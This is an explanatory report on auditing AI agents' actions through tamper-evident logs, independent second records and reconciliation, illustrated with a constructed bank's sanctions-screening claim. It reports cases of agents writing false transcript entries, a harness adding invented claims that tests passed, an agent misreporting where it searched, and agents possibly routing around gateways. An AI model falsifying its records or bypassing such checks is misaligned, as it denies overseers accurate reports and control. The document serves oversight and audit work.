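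| An email whose log entry names no grant, sent in an hour for which the firm lost the server's log | Undecidable for that email | A grant may have existed in the lost log |
| A signed log with three emails, and a gateway record with four | Undecidable for the fourth email | Nobody has shown that the agent sent it |

The email of 6 March went to a press address. The user may well have wanted to send it, which is consistent with the verdict. But the policy requires a grant, and the firm has only the click. The verdict also depends on the policy's wording. If P-7 had accepted a confirmation in the chat window, the same records would not have contradicted the claim, though the only evidence for it would have been the agent's own report.

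In the lost-log case, the firm lost the server's records for that hour while moving them to new storage, so it would be a mistake to call the email a violation. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. This is fair to an unlucky firm, but it lets a dishonest firm do better by losing a damaging record than by keeping it. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty a missing record creates, but does not answer. A customer can settle this by contract, for example by making the loss of a required record a breach with its own penalty.

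### Why one log can fit two histories

The demand for a second record may look like excessive caution, so Zhao backs it with a short proof. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may leave out an action, but they never log one that did not happen.
- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records what passes through it. The audited team cannot alter or forge its records.
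- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log. The proof compares two possible versions of March:

1. In one version, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. The log lists a and b, and the claim is true.
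2. In the other, the agent also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out. The log again lists a and b, but the claim is false.
3. The auditor reads the same log in both versions, so any fixed rule gives the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version without it.
5. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable".

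The gateway's record differs between the two versions. Signatures and another party's copy of the log's fingerprint would not help, because they would be the same in both. If the gateway recorded that the agent sent c, and a complete log of grants contains no grant for c, the auditor can return "contradicted".

METR found that agents made false entries in some of their own transcripts in the July 2026 incident, so the assumption that nobody logs invented actions does not always hold. Dropping that assumption strengthens the case against relying on the log, because even more histories would fit the same entries. But it also weakens some contradictions, since the agent might have invented a forbidden action if its own log is the only evidence of it.

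A sound rule also has to meet a higher standard than courts or auditors apply in practice. Financial auditors test samples and accept a small risk of error, but Zhao leaves sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter) out of the method. A judge may reasonably believe a careful operator's log even though the claim is undecidable in this strict sense. The proof shows that the claim cannot be supported without independent coverage, but it does not establish that a gateway is enough, because an agent might find a route around it.

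Nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment. Zhao outlines a way to do so in which testers plant known violations in a full set of records, delete some fields and entries, re-sign the shortened log, and count how often auditors reach the wrong verdict.

### Five ways a record can fail

A claim about a month's emails depends on being able to judge each one. Nian and colleagues, in work that Zhao co-wrote, divide that judgement into five parts, which they call dimensions of auditability. Each can fail while the other four hold, as these constructed examples from the bank show:

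| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a query to the screening company but not the name the agent sent |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the account opening but not two earlier attempts that the harness blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The policy requires an employee's approval, and the log has no field for one |
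| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A second agent ran the screening, and the log does not show which agent asked it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the number of relevant actions with a log entry, divided by the number of relevant actions. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions it covers. Suppose the hypothetical agent made 100 screening queries, and an auditor needs five fields for each, including its time. A log that kept only the time of every query would have a coverage of 100% and a fidelity of 20%. An operator can calculate fidelity from its own log, but not coverage, because the denominator includes actions that the log may have missed.

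An unsolved problem with lifecycle coverage is that when no entry mentions an approval, a reader can't tell whether nobody gave one or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary. A bank can add these with little effort, and a start marker without an end marker then shows that something is missing.

### Why one missing field can be fatal

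Nian and colleagues also prove that a single missing field can make a policy undecidable, however many events the log contains. The argument takes three steps:

1. List the fields required to decide the policy. For "a screening came before the account", these might be the customer's number on the screening, the customer's number on the account, and the time of each.
2. Collect every field that survives in any entry that could bear on the policy.
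3. If a required field appears in none of them, the list is incomplete and nobody can decide the policy from the log.

If the harness doesn't record the customer's number in its screening entries, nobody can tell from those entries whether the agent screened customer B, however many there are and even if every one is correctly signed.

Nian and colleagues concede that this "is not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from how they define decidability. Their definition is also a little too strict. If a policy requires both a screening and an approval, complete records showing that no screening took place are enough to establish a violation, even if the approval field is missing. An operator should therefore list the fields needed to show compliance separately from those that would show a violation, which are usually fewer.

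The result covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from fields. It does not cover a rule such as "The agent discloses nothing that could identify the customer." A log can preserve the agent's message, but someone has to read the message to check that rule.

### What it costs, and what survives without a log

Detailed recording can add too little delay for anyone to notice, although a common objection is that it would slow agents down. Nian and colleagues measured Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. Aegis also writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of calls were delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and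 30 seconds to produce its output. The figures don't include the time a person takes to approve a held call, which is likely to be the main delay for a bank.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a busy agent would have harmless calls refused every day. A log that omits refusals would show neither the blocked attacks nor the wrongly blocked calls.

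If the log is gone, an auditor may still be able to work out which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words. Anyone with the register of keys can later estimate which agent produced each part of a text. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, it attributed 21% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives.

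This technique is a poor substitute for a log because the operator must switch it on before the agents write anything, and it shows which agent wrote a text but not which tools that agent called. At the hypothetical bank, it could help establish which agent wrote the note in a customer's file, but not whether anyone screened the customer.

The same group of researchers built all the tools behind these results and tested each one separately, but has not yet used them together to audit a deployed agent from start to finish. The delay is the most believable figure because it is simple to measure and a bank can repeat the test on its own system in an afternoon.

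### The bank's claim about sanctions screening

Suppose the hypothetical bank tells its supervisor: "We screen every new customer against sanctions lists." The supervisor wants to verify this for the accounts that the agent opened in March 2028. The bank might fill in the worksheet like this:

| Field | Entry (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Auditable claim | Every account the agent opened in March was preceded by a sanctions screening of that customer |
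| Policy and version | S-2, version 4: within the 24 hours before an account opens, the screening company must have answered a query with the applicant's full name and date of birth |
| Actions and period | Accounts opened under the agent's own login, 1 to 31 March 2028 |
| Records and writers | Core ledger (accounts department); query log (screening company); harness log (agent team) |
| Contradicted if | The ledger shows an account that the agent opened, and the company's log, complete from 29 February to 31 March, has no answer that meets S-2 |
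| Supported if | The ledger includes every account the agent opened in March, and each has an answer that meets S-2 |
| Otherwise | Undecidable, with the missing record named |
| Out of reach | Whether the sanctions lists were correct, and whether the applicant gave a real name |

The company's log has to start on 29 February because a screening from that day could still be valid for an account opened early on 1 March. The bank's response to a match reported by the company needs a separate claim, with a record of who cleared the match and why.

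The bank's policy is stricter than the American rule, so a contradicted claim would not automatically mean that the bank had broken the law. The rule, published in the eCFR, requires a bank to compare customers with government lists of terrorists within a reasonable time after opening the account, unless another federal rule sets an earlier deadline. In Europe, guidelines from the European Banking Authority have applied to payment providers since 30 December 2025, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. Under those guidelines, as Freshfields summarises them, providers must define the data they screen, the lists they screen it against, and the events that trigger a screening. All three belong in the log, because "screened" means little if nobody can tell which list the company used.

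The harness's entry for one account could look like this. The customer and all the values are invented.

```
{
  "entry": 48211,
  "run": "r-7719",
  "time": "2028-03-14T09:41:07Z",
  "agent_login": "agent-onboarding-02",
  "versions": {
    "model": "model-a-2028-01",
    "instructions": "onboarding-31",
    "harness": "5.2.0",
    "policy": "S-2 v4"
  },
  "customer": "C-20931",
  "call": "open_account",
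  "arguments": {"type": "current", "overdraft_eur": 500},
  "earlier_calls": [
    {"entry": 48205, "time": "09:39:58", "call": "open_account",
     "status": "refused", "reason": "no screening answer"},
    {"entry": 48206, "time": "09:40:02", "call": "screen_customer",
     "status": "timed out, outcome unknown"},
    {"entry": 48207, "time": "09:40:33", "call": "screen_customer",
     "retry_of": 48206, "status": "answered 09:40:35",
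     "trigger": "new customer",
     "sent": {"name": "Anna Example", "born": "1990-05-02"},
     "lists": "EU and national, 2028-03-13",
     "result": "no match", "answer_ref": "SC-f3a9-88412"}
  ],
  "approval": {
    "grant": "g-6120", "approver": "employee-417",
    "file_opened": "09:40:41", "approved": "09:41:05",
    "covers": "C-20931, current account, overdraft 500"
  },
  "outcome": {"status": "opened 09:41:08", "ledger_ref": "L-553018"}
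}
```

Each earlier call also has its own entry, written when the call happened. The account entry refers to these entries by number, so if one were missing, its number would still appear there. The query that timed out may still have reached the screening company, whose log would then show two queries where the bank had counted one. Without the retry entry, someone comparing the logs months later would have to explain the extra query. The approval refers to a grant and covers the exact overdraft limit.

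To find out which fields the claim needs, the bank can remove them one at a time and see whether the verdict survives:

- Without the customer's number, nobody can link a screening to an account, and the claim is undecidable for the whole month.
- Without the name and date of birth that the agent sent, the "no match" could be about someone else. A misspelt name is enough.
- Without the answer reference, the order of events depends on two organisations' clocks. In the sample, the answer and the opening are only 33 seconds apart.
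- Without the refused call, the verdict stands, but the supervisor would not learn that the agent first tried to open the account with no screening at all.
- Without the approval or the model version, the verdict also stands. The bank needs those fields for other claims.

An unguessable reference, issued by the screening company only together with its answer, can solve the clock problem. The bank can require that reference in every request to open an account and store it in the ledger. An account with a valid reference must then have been opened after the answer, even if the clocks disagree. If the bank also sends its customer number with each query, the supervisor can test the claim using only the ledger and the company's log. The harness's log is still useful for explaining exceptions.

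If the agent opened accounts under an employee's login, the ledger could not show which accounts fall within the claim. The bank could avoid this problem by widening the claim to all accounts opened in March, whoever opened them. If the bank screened all those customers in time, it also screened the agent's customers in time.

### Other duties as claims

The same method works for duties from the other regimes. These constructed examples leave out the policy version and the period for brevity:

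| Duty | Claim | Fields it cannot do without | Writer other than the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU anti-money-laundering rules: a person must intervene | An employee approved each account before it opened | Customer, terms approved, approver, times of approval and opening | Authorisation server and core ledger |
| EU anti-money-laundering rules: keep the files of refused applicants | The bank has a file for every applicant it refused | Application number, decision, reason, time | The website that receives applications |
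| AI Act: allow monitoring of credit assessments | The agent set every overdraft limit with the approved version of its instructions | Applicant's figures, versions of the model and instructions, limit | Core ledger, for the limit only |
| GDPR: follow the clinic's instructions | The agent opened only the charts of patients with an appointment that day | Patient, agent's own login, time, appointment | Health-record system and appointment system |

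The claim about credit assessments is the weakest of these, because only the bank's agent team records which instructions were in force. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good log of tool calls is not enough under the Act. It proposes extra fields to record when authority passes between person and system, checks by an overseer, attempts to repair a mistake, and who owned the final decision. These fields come from an interpretation of Article 12, not its wording, but at least the last one is worth adding because a refused applicant will probably want to know who made the decision.

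The claim about human approval omits the word "meaningful", which the EU rule doesn't define. The bank can replace it with something checkable, such as that the employee opened the passport image and the screening answer before approving. In the sample entry, employee 417 had the file open for 24 seconds. The supervisor judges whether that is long enough, and needs the two timestamps to do so.

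## Make later changes to the record detectable

Those 24 seconds are reliable evidence only if nobody has changed the timestamps since. If an administrator at the hypothetical bank changed 09:40:41 to 09:31:41, a hurried approval would appear to have taken more than nine minutes. A seal can expose such an edit, as long as the people who might edit the log can't also redo the seal.

### Start with a hash chain

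In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. These three entries and their four-character hashes are made up. A real hash from SHA-256, the usual method, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:28:10, application received | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:40:41, employee 417 opened the file | 7c1e | 91d4 |
| 3 | 09:41:05, employee 417 approved the account | 91d4 | e05a |

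The harness computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If the administrator edits the time in entry 2, that entry produces a different hash, say 2b87, which doesn't match the stored 91d4. Overwriting 91d4 with 2b87 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, which still contains 91d4.

But the administrator can also recompute entry 3, which gives 3f60, and then the whole chain passes every check. Computing a hash requires no secret, and a laptop can recompute a million entries in seconds. The chain now ends in 3f60 instead of e05a, but only someone who kept a copy of e05a can detect the change.

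Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own. Toraman (2026) warns in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that a chain reveals a deletion between two entries but not one at the end.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers a model's whole life, from its training data to changes in its instructions. People's approvals and waivers go into the same file, with the reasons for them. This would help the hypothetical bank show who had approved the instructions in force when its agent set an overdraft limit.

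The open-source prototype from Ojewale and colleagues has a weaker seal, a SHA-256 chain that starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". It apparently has no signature and no outside copy, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain from the first entry. Replaying the chain can't reveal a change if whoever made it also recomputed the chain, although Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. They mention signatures and outside timestamps as options for stronger deployments, but a log that outsiders have to trust needs at least something of this kind.

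### Add a signature, and ask who holds the key

If the harness signs each entry, an intruder who edits an entry but can't use the secret key will leave an invalid signature. But the bank's own agent team normally controls the key, so it can edit the chain and sign it again. Storing the key in a hardware module stops anyone from copying it, but the module will still sign whatever the harness submits.

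A signature on the record is more useful when someone other than the agent makes it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate auditing service that signs records with its own key. They argue that an agent that records itself can't give outsiders "non-repudiation", meaning evidence that the signer cannot later disown.

Still, the bank's signature commits it to what it signed. If the bank gave the man one signed copy of the log in March and a different signed copy in September, he could prove that it had produced two versions.

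*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects old entries even after an intruder has taken over the machine. The machine protects each entry with a new secret, which it computes from the previous secret with a one-way function. It then destroys the previous secret. An intruder who arrives at noon finds only the noon secret and can't work backwards to forge the morning's entries. A trusted second machine keeps the first secret so that it can check the log. If the bank runs that machine too, its staff can regenerate every secret, so the method doesn't protect the man from the bank.

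### Give someone else a checkpoint

At 09:42 the hypothetical bank could send its auditor the hash e05a and the number of entries, three. The hash covers the whole log so far, because a change to any earlier entry would change it. If the bank later presents the edited log, the auditor recomputes the chain and gets 3f60 instead of e05a. If entry 3 has disappeared, the auditor gets 91d4 and counts two entries. The auditor needs to see customer data only if there is a dispute.

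Checkpoints are small enough to send every minute, since a day's worth is 1,440 hashes, or about 46 kilobytes. The bank should send them on a fixed schedule, even when the agent is idle, so that the auditor notices if one doesn't arrive.

Anyone can buy part of this protection from a timestamp service. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the bank sends the service a hash of the log, not the log itself, and gets back a signed token with the hash, the time and a serial number. The token shows that the data existed by that time, so the bank can't write a new version in September and get a March timestamp for it, unless the service cheats or loses control of its key.

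Timestamps also help banks verify signatures on records they keep for a long time. A signature may stop verifying after its certificate expires, even though nothing is wrong with the signed record. A timestamp from before the expiry date shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The timestamp service's own certificate eventually expires too, so the bank has to get a new timestamp over the old one before that happens.

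An ordinary timestamp doesn't stop the bank from preparing two versions of the log in March, getting a timestamp for each, and later showing whichever one suits it. Both tokens would be genuine, and RFC 3161 doesn't require the timestamping service to publish a list in which the man could find the other token.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addressed the risk of a dishonest timestamp service. One of its solutions was to link each timestamp to the previous one, so that the service could not insert a backdated timestamp without changing every later one. The company Haber and Stornetta later founded printed a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, which gave every library with the newspaper a copy to check the timestamps against.

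### Prove one entry without showing the rest

To check a single entry in a chain against a later checkpoint, an auditor needs data from every entry in between, and most of those entries are about other customers.

A Merkle tree solves this by reducing all the entries to a single hash, which serves as the checkpoint. The harness hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.

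Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, give a sample proof for the last of eight entries. It contains three hashes, which an auditor would use like this:

1. Hash entry 8 and combine the result with the supplied hash of entry 7.
2. Combine that with the supplied hash that covers entries 5 and 6.
3. Combine that with the supplied hash that covers entries 1 to 4.
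4. Compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If anyone has changed a single character of entry 8, the results will differ. This is an inclusion proof, and it stays short because doubling the log adds only one hash. If the bank's log for one day has 1,192 entries, which is between 2^10 (1,024) and 2^11 (2,048), a proof needs at most 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes. A proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The bank could email the man his own entry with its proof, and he could check it against the auditor's checkpoint without seeing anyone else's data.

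Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, also used trees to prove that a log has only grown since the last check. Suppose the auditor received a root over entries 1 to 4 in the morning. In the afternoon, the bank presents a root over entries 1 to 8, along with one hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines the morning root with this hash and should get the afternoon root.

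If someone changed entry 2 at lunchtime, the afternoon root is computed from a different hash for the first four entries, and the bank can't find a hash that combines with the earlier root to produce the afternoon one. The hashes the bank supplies for this check are called a consistency proof. Most log sizes need more than one hash, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

### Stop anyone from keeping two histories

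Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed, applies Merkle trees to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A fraudulent certificate lets a criminal impersonate a bank. The companies that issue certificates submit them to public append-only logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

If the hypothetical bank registered its checkpoints in a log of this kind, it could no longer prepare two versions in March and hide one, because both would appear under its name and the auditor would ask why there were two.

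But the company that runs the public log could cheat by showing the supervisor one list and the man another. Each would receive valid proofs for the list they saw. This is called equivocation, and Toraman points out that registering a record doesn't rule it out. Someone also has to request consistency proofs and monitor the log.

An independent party, called a witness, can check that the log's earlier entries haven't been changed. The witness stores the last root it approved. When the log's operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. Since the witness handles only roots and proofs, it needs little storage and sees no customer data.

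Suppose there are three witnesses, and readers accept a root only if at least two of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. A single dishonest witness can defeat this arrangement by signing both roots, each with a different honest witness. With four witnesses and three required signatures, at least two witnesses would have to sign both roots, so the log can tolerate one dishonest witness.

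### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine most of these parts in a working prototype for agents. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100, and writes each batch's root to a public blockchain. They tested the recorder on simulated agent runs of 10,000 events and attacked the log at ten positions.

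| Attack | Detected with hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. It caught the other 90%, but evidently only because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did could have changed any entry in the plain chain without detection. Merkle roots that the operator stores itself have the same weakness. Only the method in the last column gives real protection against the bank's own administrators.

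Sealing, like the policy checks in Aegis, is unlikely to slow an agent noticeably. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The larger figures are totals, although the paper's abstract describes them as what the system adds. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the blockchain transaction, but a production system could do this in the background.

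The cost of writing to a blockchain depends heavily on which blockchain the operator uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. For 100,000 events, they estimated a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but leave less of the log open to rewriting. At one event per second, batches of 100 let the operator rewrite up to 100 seconds of log before publishing the next root, while batches of 1,000 allow about 17 minutes.

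### The IETF's transparency standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as a proposed standard in June 2026. SCITT generalises Certificate Transparency from certificates to any signed statement. It was designed with software suppliers in mind, but it can also cover an agent's log entries.

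The party that makes a statement signs it and sends it to a transparency service, which runs an append-only log. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published policy, adds it to the log, and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone who has the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. If a statement contains patient or customer data, its author can sign and register a hash of the content instead and keep the content on its own systems.

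A service may register statements in a different order from the one in which they were signed, unless its policy guarantees the same order. Without that guarantee, the constructed bank couldn't use registration order to prove that a screening came before an account. Readers should also reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. Otherwise, an operator could register the convenient entries and hand over the rest unregistered.

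A statement can carry receipts from several services, which protects the reader if one of them closes or cheats. Slides from a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's SCITT working group report a test in which two independent services registered the same statement and both receipts passed verification (IETF, 2026).

The standard doesn't define what an agent's entry should contain. Several individuals have proposed formats, including those in Toraman's draft and *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, but none is an IETF standard. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign the records and an independent custodian run the transparency service. A buyer should look for this split, because a bank that ran its own service would be issuing receipts to itself.

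In July the working group was still considering whether to wind down, take on new work, or just keep a list of formats for others to use. The formal calls on its IETF mailing list between late September and mid-October concerned receipt formats, not agent records. For now, the label "SCITT-compatible" describes only a product's envelope and receipt, so two compatible products may record quite different fields.

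### Public blockchain or timestamp service?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only option that does not require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. They reached this conclusion by reasoning about the alternatives, without building or testing a timestamp service for comparison. They accept that a timestamp service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

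This advantage is limited. The parties still need to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the operator's recorder. Otherwise, the operator could keep a second history under another account. The blockchain also stores only a 32-byte root for each batch, so the operator has to supply the entry and the proof. If it has lost them, the root shows only that some log existed.

A blockchain removes the dependence on a single company, which might go bankrupt, lose its key or collude with the operator. Using two unrelated timestamp services removes much of that risk with less effort. The bank in the constructed example has a known supervisor and a known auditor, so it should send checkpoints to the auditor and buy timestamps. I would consider a blockchain mainly when agents of two companies deal with each other across borders and no contract names a timestamp service.

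### What EU law presumes

In the EU, an ordinary timestamp service has another advantage if its provider is "qualified", meaning that a national authority has approved it and supervises it. Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation (2014), the EU's law on electronic signatures and similar services, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct time and that the data attached to it is intact. Anyone who disputes this has to bring evidence against it. Courts can't reject other timestamps merely because they are electronic or not qualified, but the party that relies on one may have to prove that it works.

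A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers, a category that can include blockchains. Records in a qualified ledger are presumed to be intact and in the right chronological order. But a ledger can qualify only if one or more qualified providers create and manage it, and Ethereum doesn't because thousands of unconnected operators run it. A root on Ethereum is therefore admissible as evidence but doesn't get the presumption.

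The presumption for a timestamp covers the data the service stamped. If the service stamped a checkpoint, the bank also needs an inclusion proof to connect the man's entry to it, and probably an expert to explain the proof to the judge.

The regulation also uses the term "electronic seal" for what is roughly an organisation's signature. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and comes from that organisation. This could work against the man if the bank edited its log in September and then applied its qualified seal, because the edited log would be presumed intact. To rebut that presumption, he would need evidence from before the edit, such as the auditor's checkpoint from March, so he should ask whether any exists.

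### What no seal can show

Receipts and legal presumptions don't help with entries that were false from the start, or with actions that the harness never logged. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who issued it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't try to provide completeness. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers.

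An entry is also unprotected until the first checkpoint that covers it has left the operator's control. With a checkpoint every minute, an administrator has up to a minute to change an entry, and a script needs far less time. An operator can extend this period by sending checkpoints late, so the recipient should record when each one arrives and follow up on delays.

For the most serious actions, the bank can almost eliminate the time in which a log entry could be changed undetected. It can set the core ledger to open an account only after the harness supplies an outside service's receipt for the log entry. That entry is written before the account opens, so it can record only the request, and the outcome needs a second entry with its own receipt.

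## Show that nothing was left out

A seal protects only what the harness has written down. To find actions that the harness never logged, an auditor has to match the log, entry by entry, with a record from a second writer that neither the agent nor its harness controls. This matching, called reconciliation, has to run in both directions to find both actions that the log omits and logged actions that the second writer never saw.

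### Reconcile the bank's screenings

In the constructed example, the bank has told its supervisor that it screened each customer against sanctions lists before the agent opened their account in March 2028. The supervisor obtains three records, counts each customer once and leaves out applicants the bank refused.

| What the supervisor counts (constructed) | Writer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the agent opened | Core ledger | 1,200 |
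| Screenings of those customers | Screening company | 1,198 |
| Screenings of those customers | Harness | 1,192 |
| Screenings that appear in both logs | Screening company and harness | 1,190 |

The company's log contains 1,198 screenings and the harness's log contains 1,192, a difference of six. Matching the entries one by one gives 1,190 matches and ten discrepancies, of which eight are screenings that only the company recorded and two are screenings that only the harness recorded. The difference in totals is smaller because the two extra harness entries offset two of the missing ones. If the harness had logged eight extra entries instead of two, both totals would have been 1,198, and comparing them would have found nothing wrong.

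The two surplus entries belong to customers who have an account but no screening in the company's log. If that log is complete from 29 February to 31 March, the bank opened those accounts without screening the customers, and the records contradict its claim. If the company lost part of its log, the records may not be enough to determine whether the claim is true.

The supervisor needs evidence that the company's log is complete. If the company charges per query, its invoice gives a separate count of the queries. If it numbers its answers in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that an answer is missing. The supervisor should also rule out mix-ups, such as a mistyped customer number that leaves a genuine screening without a matching record.

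The eight missing entries are record-keeping faults and don't contradict the claim, because the company did screen those customers. The bank should still find out why the entries are missing, because the same fault may also have lost entries for identity checks, and there is no second record that would reveal those gaps.

The supervisor has to compare the contents of the entries as well as their number. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle that reported a search in the Montreal region when it had requested one in Ashburn. Both records contained one search, so comparing counts would not have revealed the error. The hypothetical bank's agent could likewise screen the wrong name, and the supervisor could detect this only by comparing the name and date of birth in each log.

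### Where a second writer can sit

In the bank's case, the screening company already keeps a log. For other actions, an operator may have to add a second writer, and there are four main places to put one.

| Position | What it can record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and the model | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether an action that the model requested took place |
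| In the operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | What happened inside another company's service |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | Each tool call, with its arguments | Actions that took another route |
| At the tool owner | The request it received and what it did | What the agent did elsewhere |

A recorder in the operating system can work without any change to the harness. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the traffic between an agent and its model and also follows the programs the agent starts. The recorder slowed three programming tasks by about 3% on average.

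Such a recorder can lose track of delayed effects. For example, if an agent schedules a job to run an hour later, the operating system's own scheduler starts the job, so a recorder that follows only the agent's programs misses it (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentLoupe*). Bao and colleagues' tool labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later uses the file. It traced two staged attacks back to the exchange with the model that caused them, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong.

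An operator can use a gateway to block each action until it has been recorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which software outside the agent must store a record of each action before the action can run, so every executed action has an entry. This works only if the agent has no other way to act. Because the entry is written before the action runs, showing the outcome requires a second entry or the tool owner's record.

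The tool owner is best placed to say what happened in its own system. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the tool owner sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond.

The first three positions usually belong to the operator. The screening company's log is therefore more useful to the constructed bank's supervisor than any recorder the bank could install on its own machines.

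### What readers of a single log miss

If a second writer is expensive, an operator may hope that a careful reader can judge the log without one. Dai and colleagues tested this on programming agents in *Hearsay* (September 2026, revised November). They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, using models from three companies and limiting each run to seven minutes.

They began by auditing sixteen agent frameworks, meaning software that includes a harness or that developers use to build one. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log to which entries are only added, but the framework is the only writer. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model judged the source code, and a model from a second company also found that none qualified. No person rechecked these particular verdicts, and the audit left out products without public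 source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a paragraph in which the agent claimed to have rerun the tests and seen them all pass. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, so a sealed log offered to a buyer as proof of completeness may still be missing entries.

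Dai and colleagues had three models and a panel of volunteers read 115 records in which a script had removed, changed or invented one item, along with the 115 originals. No model saw both copies of a record together, and each volunteer saw at most one of the two.

| Reader | Altered records it noticed | Originals it wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
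| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the originals. Dai and colleagues had improved the forgery script until a model given both copies side by side did little better than chance, so clumsier edits would be easier to detect.

Missing replies were even harder to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked models directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as doubtful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Stronger models released since may well catch more contradictions, but a log that is consistent without the missing entry gives them no further evidence of the omission.

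The three models correctly named the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs with the log, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore have a program, not the model, label who wrote each passage.

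### What the outside ledger caught

Dai and colleagues' second writer has two parts. One logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other logs the programs that start and the files that change. Together they produce a ledger outside the harness. One check looks for items in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record, and a second check does the reverse. Both checks are ordinary programs that compare text, so they don't depend on a reader's judgement.

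On the 28 runs with false records, the two checks found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs. The later tests were closer to an auditor's situation, because they ran the checks on one record at a time, without its original.

| Test | Altered records reported | Clean records the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exemptions named beforehand |
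| Runs with another company's model, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
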